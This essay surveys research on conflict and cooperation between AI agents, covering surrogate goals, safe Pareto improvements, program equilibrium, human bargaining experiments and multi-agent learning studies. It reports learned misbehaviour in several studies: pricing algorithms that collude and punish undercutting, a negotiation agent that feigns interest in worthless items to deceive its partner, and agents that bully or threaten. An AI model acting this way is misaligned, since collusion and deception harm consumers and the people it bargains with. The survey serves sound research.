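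Surrogate goals might encourage threats, because a threat that is easier to carry out is worth making against a slightly more stubborn target. Without a surrogate goal, a threat is worth making if the target refuses less than 71.4 per cent of the time. With one, the threshold rises to 72.5 per cent. A target that refuses 72 per cent of the time would therefore be worse off with a surrogate goal, since it would face threats that nobody would otherwise have made, but this happens only in the narrow range between the two thresholds.

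Credibility is a much bigger difficulty. The hospital doesn't care about the meaningless file, so if the file is threatened, its best choice is to refuse and let the extortionist delete it. An extortionist who expects this will go back to threatening the records. The system therefore has to respond to threats against the file almost exactly as it would to threats against the records. If it refuses 10 per cent of threats against the records, the extortionist will prefer to threaten the file only if the system refuses fewer than about 10.14 per cent of threats against the file. Developers could allow more room for error by making the file cheaper still to attack, but that would widen the range in which extra threats are profitable.

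Clifton saw that such steadiness would be hard to demonstrate. Others are unlikely to be able to easily identify an AI system's goals, so the system would have to signal its surrogate goal through its actions, perhaps in ways that set back its true goals. Clifton suggested zero-knowledge proofs, which let one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything more. The target might use one to reveal its surrogate goal but not how it will respond to a threat. Another problem is that the reasons for adopting one surrogate goal may also be reasons for adopting a second to protect the first, and so on. Each new goal must be more attractive to threaten than the last, so the target could end up giving away much more than with only one.

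Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer turned the idea into a more general theory. A *Pareto improvement* is a change that makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. Theirs is *safe* because the players do not need to predict how the original game would have gone. In the table, the second column is at least as good as the first for both sides in every row, so the target does not need to know how often it would have refused a threat. This seems to answer the objection, because the advice does not depend on that missing number. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) widened the definition to any change in the players' strategies that guarantees a Pareto improvement, whatever strategies they started with. For example, in what the paper calls renegotiation, two programs could run as before, check whether the result is wasteful and, if it is, replace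 it with one that is better for both.

The guarantee depends on the agents behaving in the new game as they would have in the old one. Suppose that in a game of Chicken, each driver now loses 5 in a crash instead of 10. No outcome is worse for either driver than before. But if the drivers move to the new equilibrium in which both randomise, each drives straight on one time in five, up from one in ten. They crash four times as often, and each expects −0.2 instead of −0.1. A proof can establish that an improvement is safe for agents whose underlying choices stay the same, but only observation can establish whether real agents are like that.

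Researchers have kept developing the theory of safe Pareto improvements. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) examines how to infer these improvements without first deciding which equilibrium the players would reach, and *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (2026) examines how widely they apply. Sauerberg and Oesterheld have worked on a version that relies on commitments others can verify afterwards, which bears on the credibility problem.

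### Programs that read each other

The fourth model, the program game, is most closely related to machines. Each player submits a computer program that can read the other player's program before choosing a move. A *program equilibrium* is a pair of programs in which neither player can do better by submitting a different one.

Tennenholtz defined program equilibrium in 2004. His two-line program for the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperates if the other player's program is identical to it and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, each gets −1 instead of the usual −2. If one player submits anything else, the program defects and that player gets −2 at best, so neither has a reason to change. According to *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022), McAfee had found the same program in 1984 and Howard in 1988, long before there were AI systems that could use it.

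The solution is fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that if one player adds a comment to its code, the two programs are no longer identical and both defect, even though the comment doesn't change what the program does. Two companies that wrote their programs separately would almost certainly fail to cooperate.

In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), programs decide whether to cooperate by proving theorems about each other's behaviour instead of comparing their text. In the simplest case, a program cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two such programs cooperate, rather than waiting for each other for ever, because of a theorem by the logician Martin Löb. Suppose there were a proof that both cooperate. Each program would find it and cooperate, so the statement would be true.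 The programs can prove that this follows. Löb's theorem states that a formal system able to prove "if this statement is provable, it is true" can also prove the statement itself, so the proof exists and both programs cooperate. They don't need to have the same code, and they never cooperate with a program that defects. A 2016 paper extended the result to programs with limited computing power.

Oesterheld's version is easier to run. His program cooperates outright a small fraction of the time, say one time in twenty, and otherwise simulates the opponent's response to it and copies that. If the programs never cooperated outright, two of them would simulate each other endlessly. Instead, they always end up cooperating, because the chain of simulations eventually reaches one that cooperates outright, after 20 steps on average at that rate.

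A player could try to exploit this by submitting a program that always defects. It would get 0 one time in twenty and −2 otherwise, an average of −1.9, which is worse than the −1 it would get by cooperating. The exploitation is possible because the simulation-based program sometimes cooperates outright, which the proof-based programs never do. Making it do so less often leaves less to exploit but makes the simulations longer. Changing a comment in a program's code makes no difference.

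By 2022 there was a little experimental evidence. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) mentions a single published machine-learning study of program equilibrium, by Hutter (2020). Following Oesterheld, Hutter fixed the structure of the programs in advance and left the agents only a few numbers to learn. Agents trained with either of two methods that account for how the opponent learns settled on mutual cooperation. This is encouraging, but a person had already done the hard part, inventing the program.

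Program equilibrium shows that agents who can read one another's code can sustain cooperation even if they interact only once. But an agent that relies on this has to know that the program it reads is the program that will act. In Clifton's example, two robots each announce a decision by pressing a button. A robot may read the other's code correctly and still not know whether that code controls the finger that presses the button. Researchers needed real systems to study how much inspection can reveal when behaviour comes from millions of learned numbers instead of a few readable lines. Language models that write and submit programs have since made it possible to test part of the theory.

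### Choosing among equilibria

These theorems are true whether or not any AI system exists. Fearon's calculation would be correct even if no machine ever bargained with another, and Tennenholtz's result that two programs cooperate holds even if nobody runs them. But to apply a theorem, a developer has to know whether its conditions hold, and nobody could find that out for advanced AI systems in 2020. The objection was therefore right about the use of the theory but wrong about its validity. It also understated how much could be tested. An experimenter can work out exactly what to measure from a threshold such as 3/7 or 0.1, even if the first agents available are people or simple programs.

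The most serious gap is that a game can have many equilibria. Program games have a great many, since suitable programs can sustain a wide range of payoffs, as Rubinstein and Tennenholtz proved. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, my program could defect 49 per cent of the time if yours always cooperates, and defect always if it doesn't. Always cooperating would then be your best reply, because you would get −1.98, slightly better than the −2 from mutual defection. Your program could follow the same rule against mine. Each of these outcomes is an equilibrium, but if we both submit programs that follow this rule, both will defect.

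Clifton (2020), in *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment*, applied this to a world in which several developers release agents that act for different people. Ideally, everyone involved would consider the outcome fair, and no developer would gain by releasing a different kind of agent, so the arrangement would enforce itself. But the agents could still do terribly together if each developer built its agent for a different fair and stable arrangement.

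Suppose that two laboratories separately train agents to play Chicken repeatedly, and that both groups learn to take turns. Each group also learns a convention for who drives straight in the odd rounds. When an agent from one laboratory meets an agent from the other, both may have learned to go first. They then crash in every odd round and both swerve in every even round, for an average of −5 each. Neither laboratory would have seen a crash when its own agents played each other. Learning agents have since failed in much this way in experiments.

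Clifton thought beliefs raise a similar difficulty, the *prior selection problem*. A prior is the probability an agent gives to something before seeing the relevant evidence. Suppose that, in the threat game without a surrogate goal, the target is unsure whether the threatener has really bound itself to carry out the threat. The target loses 5 if it gives in and 10 if the threat is carried out, so it should give in only if it thinks the threat is more than 50 per cent likely to be real. Suppose the target puts the probability at 30 per cent, but the threatener believes the target puts it at 70. The threatener commits itself and the target refuses, so the threatener gets −2 and the target gets −10, the worst outcome for both. If they had agreed on 30 per cent, the threatener would not have made the threat, and if they had agreed on 70, the target would have given in.

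Much of game theory assumes that players start with the same prior. Fearon relied on a related argument by John Harsanyi, that rational agents with the same information should reach the same beliefs. Separately trained AI systems might reach different beliefs from the same information, especially about whether another system is bluffing, because evidence on that question is often weak.

Unlike the other missing quantities, the priors and equilibria of future agents could not yet be measured, because they depended on choices developers had still to make about how to train the agents and what to train them with. Developers could settle some of those choices together in advance, for example by agreeing on a bargaining procedure for the highest-stakes encounters and a way to form beliefs during them. A developer working alone cannot show that an agent is safe just by examining it, because the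 outcome also depends on what other developers have built.

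## Experiments with people and with hand-written programs

By 2020, researchers had been running experiments on conflict for decades, using volunteers who bargained for real money and hand-written computer programs. These experiments could not refute claim 1, that no existing system had the capacities that worried Clifton, because volunteers can't rewrite themselves or inspect one another's code, and a hand-written program does only what its author chose. But they bear on claim 3, that nobody can correct a theory that nobody can test, because the theory was originally mostly about people and states. They also give some evidence on claim 2, that results would not carry over, since a researcher can check whether a finding from one group or game holds in another.

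### Tit-for-tat and its critics

In 1979 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited 14 experts on the Prisoner's Dilemma to submit computer programs that would play the game repeatedly. He reported the results in *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1980). On each move, each program earned 3 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, it earned 5 and the other earned nothing. Each program played 200 moves against every other entry, against a copy of itself and against a program that chose at random. The program with the highest total score won.

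Two programs that always cooperated would each earn 600 from a match. Tit-for-tat won the tournament with an average of 504. It cooperates on the first move and then copies the other player's previous move. It never defects more often than its opponent, so it can't outscore any of them, and it won by doing fairly well against most of them. Axelrod thought it succeeded because it was never the first to defect, retaliated and forgave quickly, and was clear enough for opponents to understand. He then ran a larger tournament with 63 programs, whose authors knew the first result and his explanation of it, and made the length of the matches unpredictable so that nobody could plan for the last move. Tit-for-tat won again.

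The result surprised Axelrod. Tit-for-tat was the simplest program submitted, and nearly all the experts had expected a cleverer one to win. The experiment corrected expert opinion about a social dilemma without any advanced AI, which counts against claim 3.

The lesson may not extend to other tournament formats. In *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015) reused the scores from the 1979 tournament in a different format. They split the 15 programs into three groups of five, sent each group's winner to a final, and repeated this for all 756,756 possible splits. Tit-for-tat won 11 per cent of the time, while the original runner-up, by Nicolaus Tideman and Paula Chieruzzi, won 30 per cent.

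The match scores show why. Tit-for-tat scored 595 against Tideman and Chieruzzi's program, which scored 600, as would happen if both cooperated for 198 moves and Tideman and Chieruzzi's program then defected on the last two. Five points can decide a final between programs that otherwise cooperate. Tit-for-tat's original lead came from other matches. The order of the top eight programs depended largely on how they did against two lower-ranked entries, which Axelrod called kingmakers, and tit-for-tat scored 597 against each.

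How often people cooperate also depends on the payoffs. Rapoport and colleagues cite a 1965 comparison of seven versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma with different payoffs, in which the rate of cooperation ranged from 26.8 to 77.4 per cent.

In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) got the surviving code of the programs in the larger tournament running again and repeated the tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won about 63 per cent of the runs. A program by Otto Borufsen, which originally came third, won about 31 per cent, so a different set of random numbers could easily have given Axelrod another winner.

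Tit-for-tat did worse when Knight and colleagues flipped one move in a hundred at random. If two copies of tit-for-tat are cooperating and one defects by accident, the other copies the defection, the first copies that, and they take turns exploiting each other until another accident changes the pattern. Meanwhile they average 2.5 points a move instead of 3. Borufsen's program has rules for escaping such cycles, and it finished tenth under this noise, ahead of tit-for-tat. It was also the best of the original entries, in 16th place, when Knight and colleagues ran a tournament without noise among 272 strategies. Researchers had trained 11 of the top 16 strategies by computer instead of writing them by hand.

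A critic could fairly cite this in support of claim 2. If the winner depends on the format, the noise and the other entrants, lessons about advanced AI drawn from tit-for-tat's victories would be shaky. But the doubts about tit-for-tat came largely from running or re-analysing tournaments, which is how a testable theory should improve. The correction was slow, and Rapoport and colleagues complained that hundreds of publications over more than thirty years had recommended tit-for-tat for conflicts of this kind.

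### Turning down money

In the *ultimatum game*, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. A rejection leaves both with nothing. This is a small-scale bargaining failure, since almost any division would have been better for both.

Henrich, McElreath and colleagues (2006), in *Costly Punishment Across Human Societies*, ran the ultimatum game and two related games among 1,762 adults in 15 populations on five continents, including American students, Kenyan herders and Tanzanian foragers. Players divided a sum equal to a day's local wage. They did not know who their partners were and played only once, so they had no reputation to protect. Before hearing the offer, the responder had to commit to which offers they would accept, in steps of 10 per cent.

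People who cared only about money would accept any positive offer, but 56.5 per cent rejected an offer of 10 per cent. The rate varied widely between populations. In five, including the Tsimane of Bolivia and the Samburu of Kenya, fewer than 15 per cent rejected such an offer, while in four others more than 60 per cent did. In six of the 14 non-student populations, some people rejected offers of more than half.

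Uninvolved people were also willing to pay to punish. In another of the games, two players had a sum of money to divide, and a third player started with half that amount. The third player could give up a fifth of their own money to make the first player lose 30 per cent of the sum being divided. If the first player had given the second nothing, two-thirds of the third players paid.

These results bear most directly on claim 3. Economists designed the games to test the prediction of narrow self-interest, and the prediction failed. The results also bear on claim 2. If the sum is 100 and 56.5 per cent of people reject an offer of 10, a proposer who makes that offer keeps about 39 on average. Where fewer than 15 per cent reject it, the proposer keeps more than 76 on average. The offer that would have earned proposers the most was 10 per cent in eight populations and 50 per cent in two, so someone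 who had learned to bargain in one place could do badly in another. Two laboratories whose agents have learned different conventions face a similar problem, except that here the convention is a sense of how much unfairness to tolerate.

Some researchers doubted that the games show much even about people. The Psychologist reported that the evolutionary psychologist John Tooby was wary of reading too much into them, because our ancestors lived in small groups where everybody knew everybody. They would rarely have met anonymous strangers, so evolution would not have prepared people to deal with them. If Tooby was right, some of the people who turned down money may have been following habits that make sense among neighbours.

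A sceptic about AI conflict would object that evolution and culture gave people their taste for punishing unfairness, and that an AI system might not have it. The game also doesn't test commitment races. Proposers couldn't see the responders' commitments before making an offer, so nobody could gain by committing first.

### War for small stakes

Fearon argued that war can result from the two sides' inability to commit to a settlement, as well as from private information. Suppose A and B dispute a territory that yields 100 this year and 100 next year. A would win a war now with probability 0.8, but B is growing stronger, and next year A's chance will be only 0.2. A war costs each side 20, and the winner of a war this year keeps the territory for both years.

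If A attacks now, it expects 140 (0.8 × 200 − 20). If it waits, B will have no reason next year to give A more than A could get by fighting, which is nothing (0.2 × 100 − 20). Peace is therefore worth only 100 to A even if B hands over everything this year, so A attacks, and B expects 20. Neither side has any secrets, and both would prefer a deal that gave A 160 over the two years, but B can't bind itself to hand over the second part.

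Quek (2015), in *Rationalist Experiments on War*, used laboratory experiments to separate the effects of commitment problems and private information. The commitment problem sharply increased how often players ended up in conflict. Private information made no significant difference when power was shifting. This doesn't show that private information is harmless, since shifting power may already have caused most of the conflict that could occur, but the experiments are evidence that the commitment problem matters more. Quek also found that the laboratory results agreed with Japan's decision to go to war in 1941.

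Renshon, Lee and Tingley (2017), in *Emotions and the Micro-Foundations of Commitment Problems*, ran two experiments and measured volunteers' emotional arousal by changes in how well their skin conducted electricity. As the theory predicts, volunteers rejected offers when they expected the opponent's power to grow. But aroused volunteers were worse at thinking ahead, which made them less prone to the commitment problem. In the example, an A that thought only about this year would compare an offer of 100 with the 60 it could expect from fighting over this year's yield, and would accept.

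In this experiment, clearer thinking caused more conflict, which is worrying if AI systems will think ahead without getting agitated. But measurements of people's skin can't show whether anything would restrain a machine in the same way, so the experiment does not refute claim 2. The follow-up experiment by Renshon and colleagues was more encouraging. It imitated the institutions states use to make commitments binding, and these helped individual players too.

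People sometimes manage without such institutions. Roman Sheremeta and colleagues found in *Commitment problems in conflict resolution* that volunteers often avoided conflict by sticking to the outcome of a procedure for settling disputes, even though no contract bound them to it. Commitment problems shrank most in groups that had paid to use the procedure. But charging for it led to more conflict overall, perhaps because fewer groups opted in. Clifton's simulated war would also require the loser to honour the result, which losers often do, at least in the laboratory.

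Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) varied the cost of fighting and found that high costs almost eliminated wars against a rising power, provided that the rising power made a large enough offer at the start. The same is true in the example, where A would keep the peace in return for the whole of this year's yield if war cost each side more than 60 instead of 20.

A laboratory can't put lives at stake, and a volunteer who loses a few dollars is a poor stand-in for a government that loses a province. The difference in stakes matters less because the models depend on how the payoffs compare, not on how large they are. A more serious problem is that B gets into trouble in the example because it can't bind itself, whereas AI systems might be able to. If they can, this cause of war may disappear while commitment races get worse, and no experiment with volunteers could show which effect would be larger.

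### People and algorithms in the same games

Clifton's agenda called for more research on how people and AI systems bargain with each other. *Cooperating with machines* (Crandall, Oudah and colleagues, 2018) had already started on this. It first compared 25 algorithms, some hand-written and some learning, across a wide range of two-player games lasting 100, 1,000 or 50,000 rounds. In a small-scale example of claim 2, a more generous version of tit-for-tat did well in Prisoner's Dilemmas but was not consistently effective in other games, particularly long ones, because it didn't adapt to its partner.

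The algorithm S++ was among the best on all six measures that Crandall and colleagues used. It works out several strategies from the rules of the game, then learns which of them to follow. In Chicken, it first tried to bully a copy of itself, then settled on fair cooperation when that failed. It learned to bully a weaker learning algorithm. Against a program called Bully, which makes tough demands and sticks to them, S++ learned to give in.

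This is the incentive behind Kokotajlo's commitment races, and it appeared in an experiment two years before Clifton's agenda. In the longest games, Bully tied with S++ for the highest average payoff of the 25 algorithms, but it ranked 20th on its worst result. Stubbornness did well on average but was risky against the wrong opponent. However, Bully was programmed to be stubborn, and S++ had no way to race to commit before it.

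Crandall and colleagues then paired S++ with people, who couldn't tell whether they were playing a person or a machine. Across four games, a person and S++ cooperated with each other in fewer than 30 per cent of rounds. People didn't consistently cooperate with one another either. The researchers therefore let players send messages before each round, and built a version of S++, called S#, that could send and respond to them. In three studies, 220 people played 472 games. In the last study, with 66 participants and three games, messages doubled the rate of mutual cooperation, both between two people and between a person and S#.

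Two copies of S# did considerably better than two people. Crandall and colleagues gave two reasons in their 2017 preprint. Many people stopped cooperating after cooperation was established, which almost always cost them money, and a sizeable share broke promises they had made in their messages. S# usually kept its word because it derived its promises from what it planned to do. It also sent more threats and insults than people did, and less praise.

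One question raised in the debate over Clifton's agenda was when people come to believe an artificial agent's commitments. The study comes close to answering this, but its participants didn't know they were dealing with an artificial agent. That probably matters, since people tend to cooperate less with machines than with other people, according to *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, a 2026 study. Who gets the machine's winnings also matters. Von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis (2023), in *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, reviewed more than 160 studies of cooperation with machines and found that researchers handled this in drastically different ways. In their own experiment with 1,198 people, participants were substantially more generous and more inclined to return favours when they knew a person would receive the machine's earnings.

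Crandall and colleagues acknowledged that they had tested S# with people in only five games, though they had some confidence that the results would generalise. The messages are a bigger limitation for studying AI conflict. Players had to choose from 19 messages that the researchers had prepared in advance, so any threat S# sent had been written by a person. The experiment therefore can't show whether a machine would take up extortion without that help.

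## Experiments with learning agents before 2022

The program S# had the rules of each game in advance and chose its threats from a list that people had written. In *multi-agent reinforcement learning*, experimenters supply less. They put several agents into a shared environment, often a simple video game, and attach numerical rewards to certain events. Each agent starts by acting more or less at random, then learns to repeat whatever earned reward. The experimenters don't tell the agents how to treat one another. Because all the agents are learning at once, a habit that earned reward early in training may stop earning it when the others change their habits.

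Between 2017 and 2021, researchers used learning agents to study fights over resources, price-fixing, haggling and disagreements about fairness. Their studies bear directly on claim 1, that no existing system had the capacities that worried the theorists. They give some evidence on claim 2, that results from simpler systems would not carry over.

### What self-interested learners did

A player in the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperates or defects in a single move, but in most real dilemmas people cooperate over time and have to learn how. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, therefore defined a *sequential social dilemma*, a game of many moves with the same conflict of interests. Researchers classify some ways of playing as cooperation and others as defection, match them against each other and record the average rewards. If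 those averages meet the conditions on R, P, T and S that define a social dilemma, the game is a sequential social dilemma.

In Gathering, one of the games Leibo and colleagues used, two agents collect apples on a grid. Each apple is worth 1 point and grows back after a while. Agents can also fire a beam, and an agent hit twice is removed from the game for a set time. Firing earns no points, so its only benefit is having the apples to oneself while the rival is away. The researchers varied how fast apples grew back and how long removal lasted, trained agents for 40 million steps, and counted how often they fired. Agents fired more when apples were scarcer or removal lasted longer. Where the firing rate changed during training, it almost always rose.

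Most of the settings that counted as social dilemmas were Prisoner's Dilemmas. Two agents that both fire tend to take turns removing each other, so each gets some time alone with the apples. An agent that never fires at an aggressive rival gets no such time.

In their other game, Wolfpack, two wolves chase prey, and the reward for a capture is larger if both wolves are close by. Agents with larger neural networks were more aggressive in Gathering but more cooperative in Wolfpack. In both games, the extra capacity helped agents learn the harder behaviour, which was hitting rivals rather than picking apples in Gathering, and hunting together rather than alone in Wolfpack. Someone who had run only Gathering might have concluded that more capable agents fight more, and would have been wrong about Wolfpack. This gives some support to claim 2.

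An agent in Gathering fires to clear the way to the apples, not to change what its rival does next. Economists found something closer to a threat in simulated markets. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) gave each of two simulated firms an algorithm that set its price. In every round the firms chose prices at the same time, knowing what both had charged recently. The algorithms used Q-learning, which keeps a table estimating the profit that will follow each combination of recent prices and possible next price, with later profit counting for less. After each round, the algorithm moves one entry part of the way towards a new estimate based on the result. For example, if the entry is 100, the new estimate is 120 and the learning rate is 0.15, the entry becomes 103. The algorithm occasionally tries a price at random.

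The algorithms typically settled on prices somewhat below what a monopolist would charge, but well above the competitive level. If one firm undercut the other, the algorithms punished the price cut for a limited period and then gradually returned to the old price. High prices alone would have been weaker evidence of collusion. In an earlier study, algorithms that had no memory of past prices, and so could not punish anyone, also kept output low and therefore prices high. Calvano and colleagues suspected that those algorithms had failed to learn the best strategy. In their own simulations, the punishments gave each firm a reason not to undercut the other. Nobody had programmed the algorithms to collude, and they could not send messages.

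Substantial collusion persisted with three or four firms, with unequal costs and with uncertain demand. But the algorithms took hundreds of thousands of rounds to finish learning. If a firm changed its price every hour, 300,000 rounds would take more than 34 years. Prices began to rise much earlier, and Calvano and colleagues treated the time scale as an open question.

In 2020 Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu reported some evidence from a real market, German petrol stations that seemed to have adopted pricing software. Profit margins rose at stations with competitors nearby, and in places with only two stations they rose only if both had adopted it. That is what one would expect if the software had learned to avoid price wars. But the economists had to infer from the prices which stations used the software, and they couldn't look inside it. In *Autonomous algorithmic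 collusion* (2021), Assad, Calvano and colleagues described self-learning software as a possible source of efficiency as well as collusion. In another article, Calvano and colleagues called collusion a real risk whose seriousness was still hard to assess.

Unlike these agents, which could not talk, the agents that Lewis, Yarats and colleagues trained at Facebook for *Deal or No Deal?* (2017) haggled in English. Two players had to divide between five and seven books, hats and balls. The whole collection was worth 10 points to each player, but they valued the items differently, and neither could see the other's values. After ten turns they could give up, which left both with nothing. The researchers collected 5,808 negotiations between people and trained a network to imitate them.

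They then improved the imitator by training it with reinforcement learning against a frozen copy of itself and by having the agent look ahead. Before each message, the agent drafted ten candidates, simulated the rest of the conversation five times for each, and sent the one with the best average result. An agent that used both methods averaged 8.3 points to the imitator's 4.2 and reached a deal 94.4 per cent of the time.

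People gave in less easily. The same agent reached a deal with them only 57.2 per cent of the time, compared with 76.5 per cent for the imitator and 80.1 per cent for two people bargaining with each other. It did well in the deals it reached, averaging 8.0 points, but its average fell to 4.6 once failures counted as zero, slightly less than the 4.7 that the imitator earned from people. Its human partners averaged 4.2, while those who faced the imitator averaged 5.8. Tougher bargaining therefore left both sides worse off, making this an early case of a learning agent causing bargaining failures.

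Lewis and colleagues explained that the agent tended to repeat the same demand in different words. This worked on the imitator, but people often preferred to walk away with nothing, as many do in the ultimatum game. Without being programmed to do so, the agents also learned to feign interest in a worthless item so that they could later "compromise" by giving it up.

### Designing learners that cooperate

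Foerster and other researchers, some of them at OpenAI, tried to prevent such outcomes by changing how agents learn. In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) observed that ordinary learning agents treat the other agent as a fixed part of the environment. Two such naive learners nearly always ended up defecting in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. With the payoffs that Clifton later used, they averaged −1.98, close to the −2 that constant mutual defection gives.

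The LOLA method takes account of the other agent's next learning step. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the numbers that determine the two agents' behaviour, and V₁(θ₁, θ₂) the first agent's expected reward. A naive learner adjusts θ₁ to raise V₁(θ₁, θ₂). A LOLA agent adjusts θ₁ to raise V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ is the change the other agent is about to make to raise its own reward. Because Δθ₂ depends on θ₁, the LOLA agent can influence what the other agent learns.

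A simplified case shows the difference. Suppose agent 2 cooperates in a share *y* of the rounds and agent 1 cooperates in a share *xy*, so that *x* measures how fully agent 1 returns cooperation. With the payoffs above, agent 1 averages −2 + 2*y* − *xy*, and agent 2 averages −2 − *y* + 2*xy*. With *y* fixed at 0.3, raising *x* lowers agent 1's payoff at a rate of 0.3, so a naive agent 1 learns to return less cooperation.

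But a higher *x* also gives agent 2 more reason to cooperate. Raising *y* changes agent 2's payoff at a rate of 2*x* − 1, which grows by 2 for each unit of *x*. If agent 2's learning steps are a fifth of that rate, raising *x* by one unit adds 0.4 to agent 2's next step. At *x* = 0.4, each unit of *y* adds 1.6 to agent 1's payoff, so the larger step adds 0.64 (1.6 × 0.4). This is more than the direct loss of 0.3, so a LOLA agent raises *x*. Once *x* passes one half, agent 2 does better by cooperating more.

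In the experiments, pairs of LOLA agents learned tit-for-tat 81.0 per cent of the time, against 20.8 per cent for pairs of naive learners. The LOLA pairs' average score was −1.06. Researchers using earlier methods had written reciprocity into the algorithm by hand. Foerster and colleagues then used the Coin Game, in which a red and a blue agent collect coins of both colours. An agent gains 1 point for any coin it picks up, but loses 2 points when a coin of its own colour is taken by the other agent. Naive learners took whatever coins they could reach, while about 80 per cent of the coins that LOLA agents took were their own colour.

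When LOLA agents had to infer the other agent's parameters from its moves instead of reading them directly, the figure in the Coin Game fell to about 60 per cent. Direct access to the parameters therefore helped, but cooperation didn't depend on it entirely.

LOLA also had a flaw in that it assumes its opponent is a naive learner, even when the opponent is another LOLA agent. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) traced some of LOLA's failures to this assumption. Each agent tries to make the other comply and persists because it expects the other to respond. *COLA* (2022) called this behaviour "arrogant". The agents are like two drivers in a game of chicken who each expect the other to swerve, except that the agents' expectation comes from their learning rule.

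*Towards cooperation in learning games* (Clifton and Riché, 2020), a working paper published by the Center on Long-Term Risk in October 2020, is about agents that continue to learn after their developers release them. It proposed learning tit-for-tat, which follows the scheme in Clifton's agenda. Each agent maximises a welfare function, here the sum of the two agents' rewards, and punishes cheating. To detect cheating, it compares how well two models explain the other agent's moves. In the first, the other agent is learning to cooperate by the same method. The second is flexible enough to fit almost any behaviour. If the flexible model fits clearly better, the agent treats the other as cheating and punishes it for one episode of 20 moves.

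Two such agents learned to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma and in the Coin Game. Their short-run scores depended on how much evidence of cheating they required before punishing. Over 4,000 moves of the Prisoner's Dilemma, two tolerant agents averaged −1.11 each. Two suspicious agents averaged −1.28 and −1.20, probably because they sometimes punished each other by mistake.

Clifton and Riché also built an exploiter, which simulated the other agent's test and cheated whenever it expected to pass. When the exploiter had correctly guessed the tolerant agent's threshold, it averaged −0.98 and the tolerant agent averaged −1.41. Against a suspicious agent, the same exploiter averaged −1.81 and the suspicious agent −0.91. All the pairings eventually settled on cooperation.

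*Foolproof Cooperative Learning* (Jacq, Perolat and colleagues, 2020) presented another algorithm that cooperated with copies of itself and resisted selfish learners. Neither design dealt with separately built agents that disagree about what cooperation is. Clifton and Riché wrote that the developers would ideally agree on a welfare function before deploying their agents, but said little about which one.

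### Agents with different ideas of fairness

Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) tested what happens when developers disagree about how their agents should cooperate. In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, they pointed out that most experiments on cooperation among learning agents had used games with one obvious way to cooperate. Two developers who want their agents to cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, don't need to discuss what that means. In what the paper calls a bargaining problem, there are several stable outcomes that can't be improved for one side without making the other worse off, and the two sides prefer different ones.

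In the simplest example, two people each choose a concert, and both get nothing if they choose different ones. In the symmetric version, Bach is worth 3 to the first person and 2 to the second, and Stravinsky is worth 2 to the first and 3 to the second. The natural solution is to toss a coin that both can see, which is optimal under every welfare function that treats the two alike.

In the asymmetric version, Bach is worth 4 to one player and 1 to the other, and Stravinsky is worth 2 to each. A developer who maximizes the total payoff will choose Bach, by 5 to 4. One who maximizes the worse-off player's payoff will choose Stravinsky, by 2 to 1. One who follows Nash and maximizes the product of the payoffs will toss a coin, since the expected payoffs of 3 and 1.5 have a product of 4.5, against 4 for either concert. Stastny and colleagues call this disagreement among people who are all trying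 to be fair *normative disagreement*. It arises even if everyone rejects obviously unreasonable outcomes, such as payoffs of 1 and 11 when 15 and 10 are available, which no impartial rule would recommend.

The researchers used four games. The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game each have one obvious form of cooperation. The repeated asymmetric concert game is a bargaining problem in which nobody gains by cheating. The fourth game is a version of the Coin Game altered to be both a social dilemma and a bargaining problem. Two coins appear at a time. The agents must step on one together to collect it, and only the agent of the matching colour can collect the other. The total reward is highest if they always collect the shared coin, but one agent gains more from that coin. Someone who cares about equality would therefore sometimes let the disadvantaged agent take the other coin without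 punishing it.

The researchers trained agents with LOLA and with a form of tit-for-tat for complex games, in which agents maximise a chosen welfare function and punish cheating. Some of the tit-for-tat agents maximised the total reward, while others maximised the total minus a penalty for inequality. They then compared *self-play*, between agents that had trained together, with *cross-play*, between agents from separate training runs, which resembles a first interaction between two companies' systems.

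The researchers gave each pair of agents the best score it earned under any of the welfare functions in use, so that they did not have to decide which idea of fairness was right. A score of 0 means that cooperation failed, and 1 means that the agents did as well as possible under at least one of these functions. Agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game typically cooperated in cross-play too. In the two bargaining problems, cross-play lowered scores slightly when the agents had the same idea of fairness and a lot when their ideas differed.

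Stastny and colleagues tested tit-for-tat agents in cross-play in an altered Coin Game. Their proposed remedy includes agents that accept either standard.

| First agent's standard | Second agent: highest total | Second agent: less inequality | Second agent: accepts either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Less inequality | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Accepts either | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

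The cooperation score fell to 0.12 when the first agent wanted the highest total and the second, disadvantaged agent wanted less inequality. With the standards swapped, it was 0.92. The disagreement probably mattered only when the disadvantaged agent wanted equality, because it would then occasionally take an extra coin and its partner would punish it. A disadvantaged agent that wanted only the highest total took no extra coins, so its partner's willingness to allow them made no difference. Different ideas of fairness therefore caused conflict only when each side's idea favoured that side, which is probably the usual case in real disputes.

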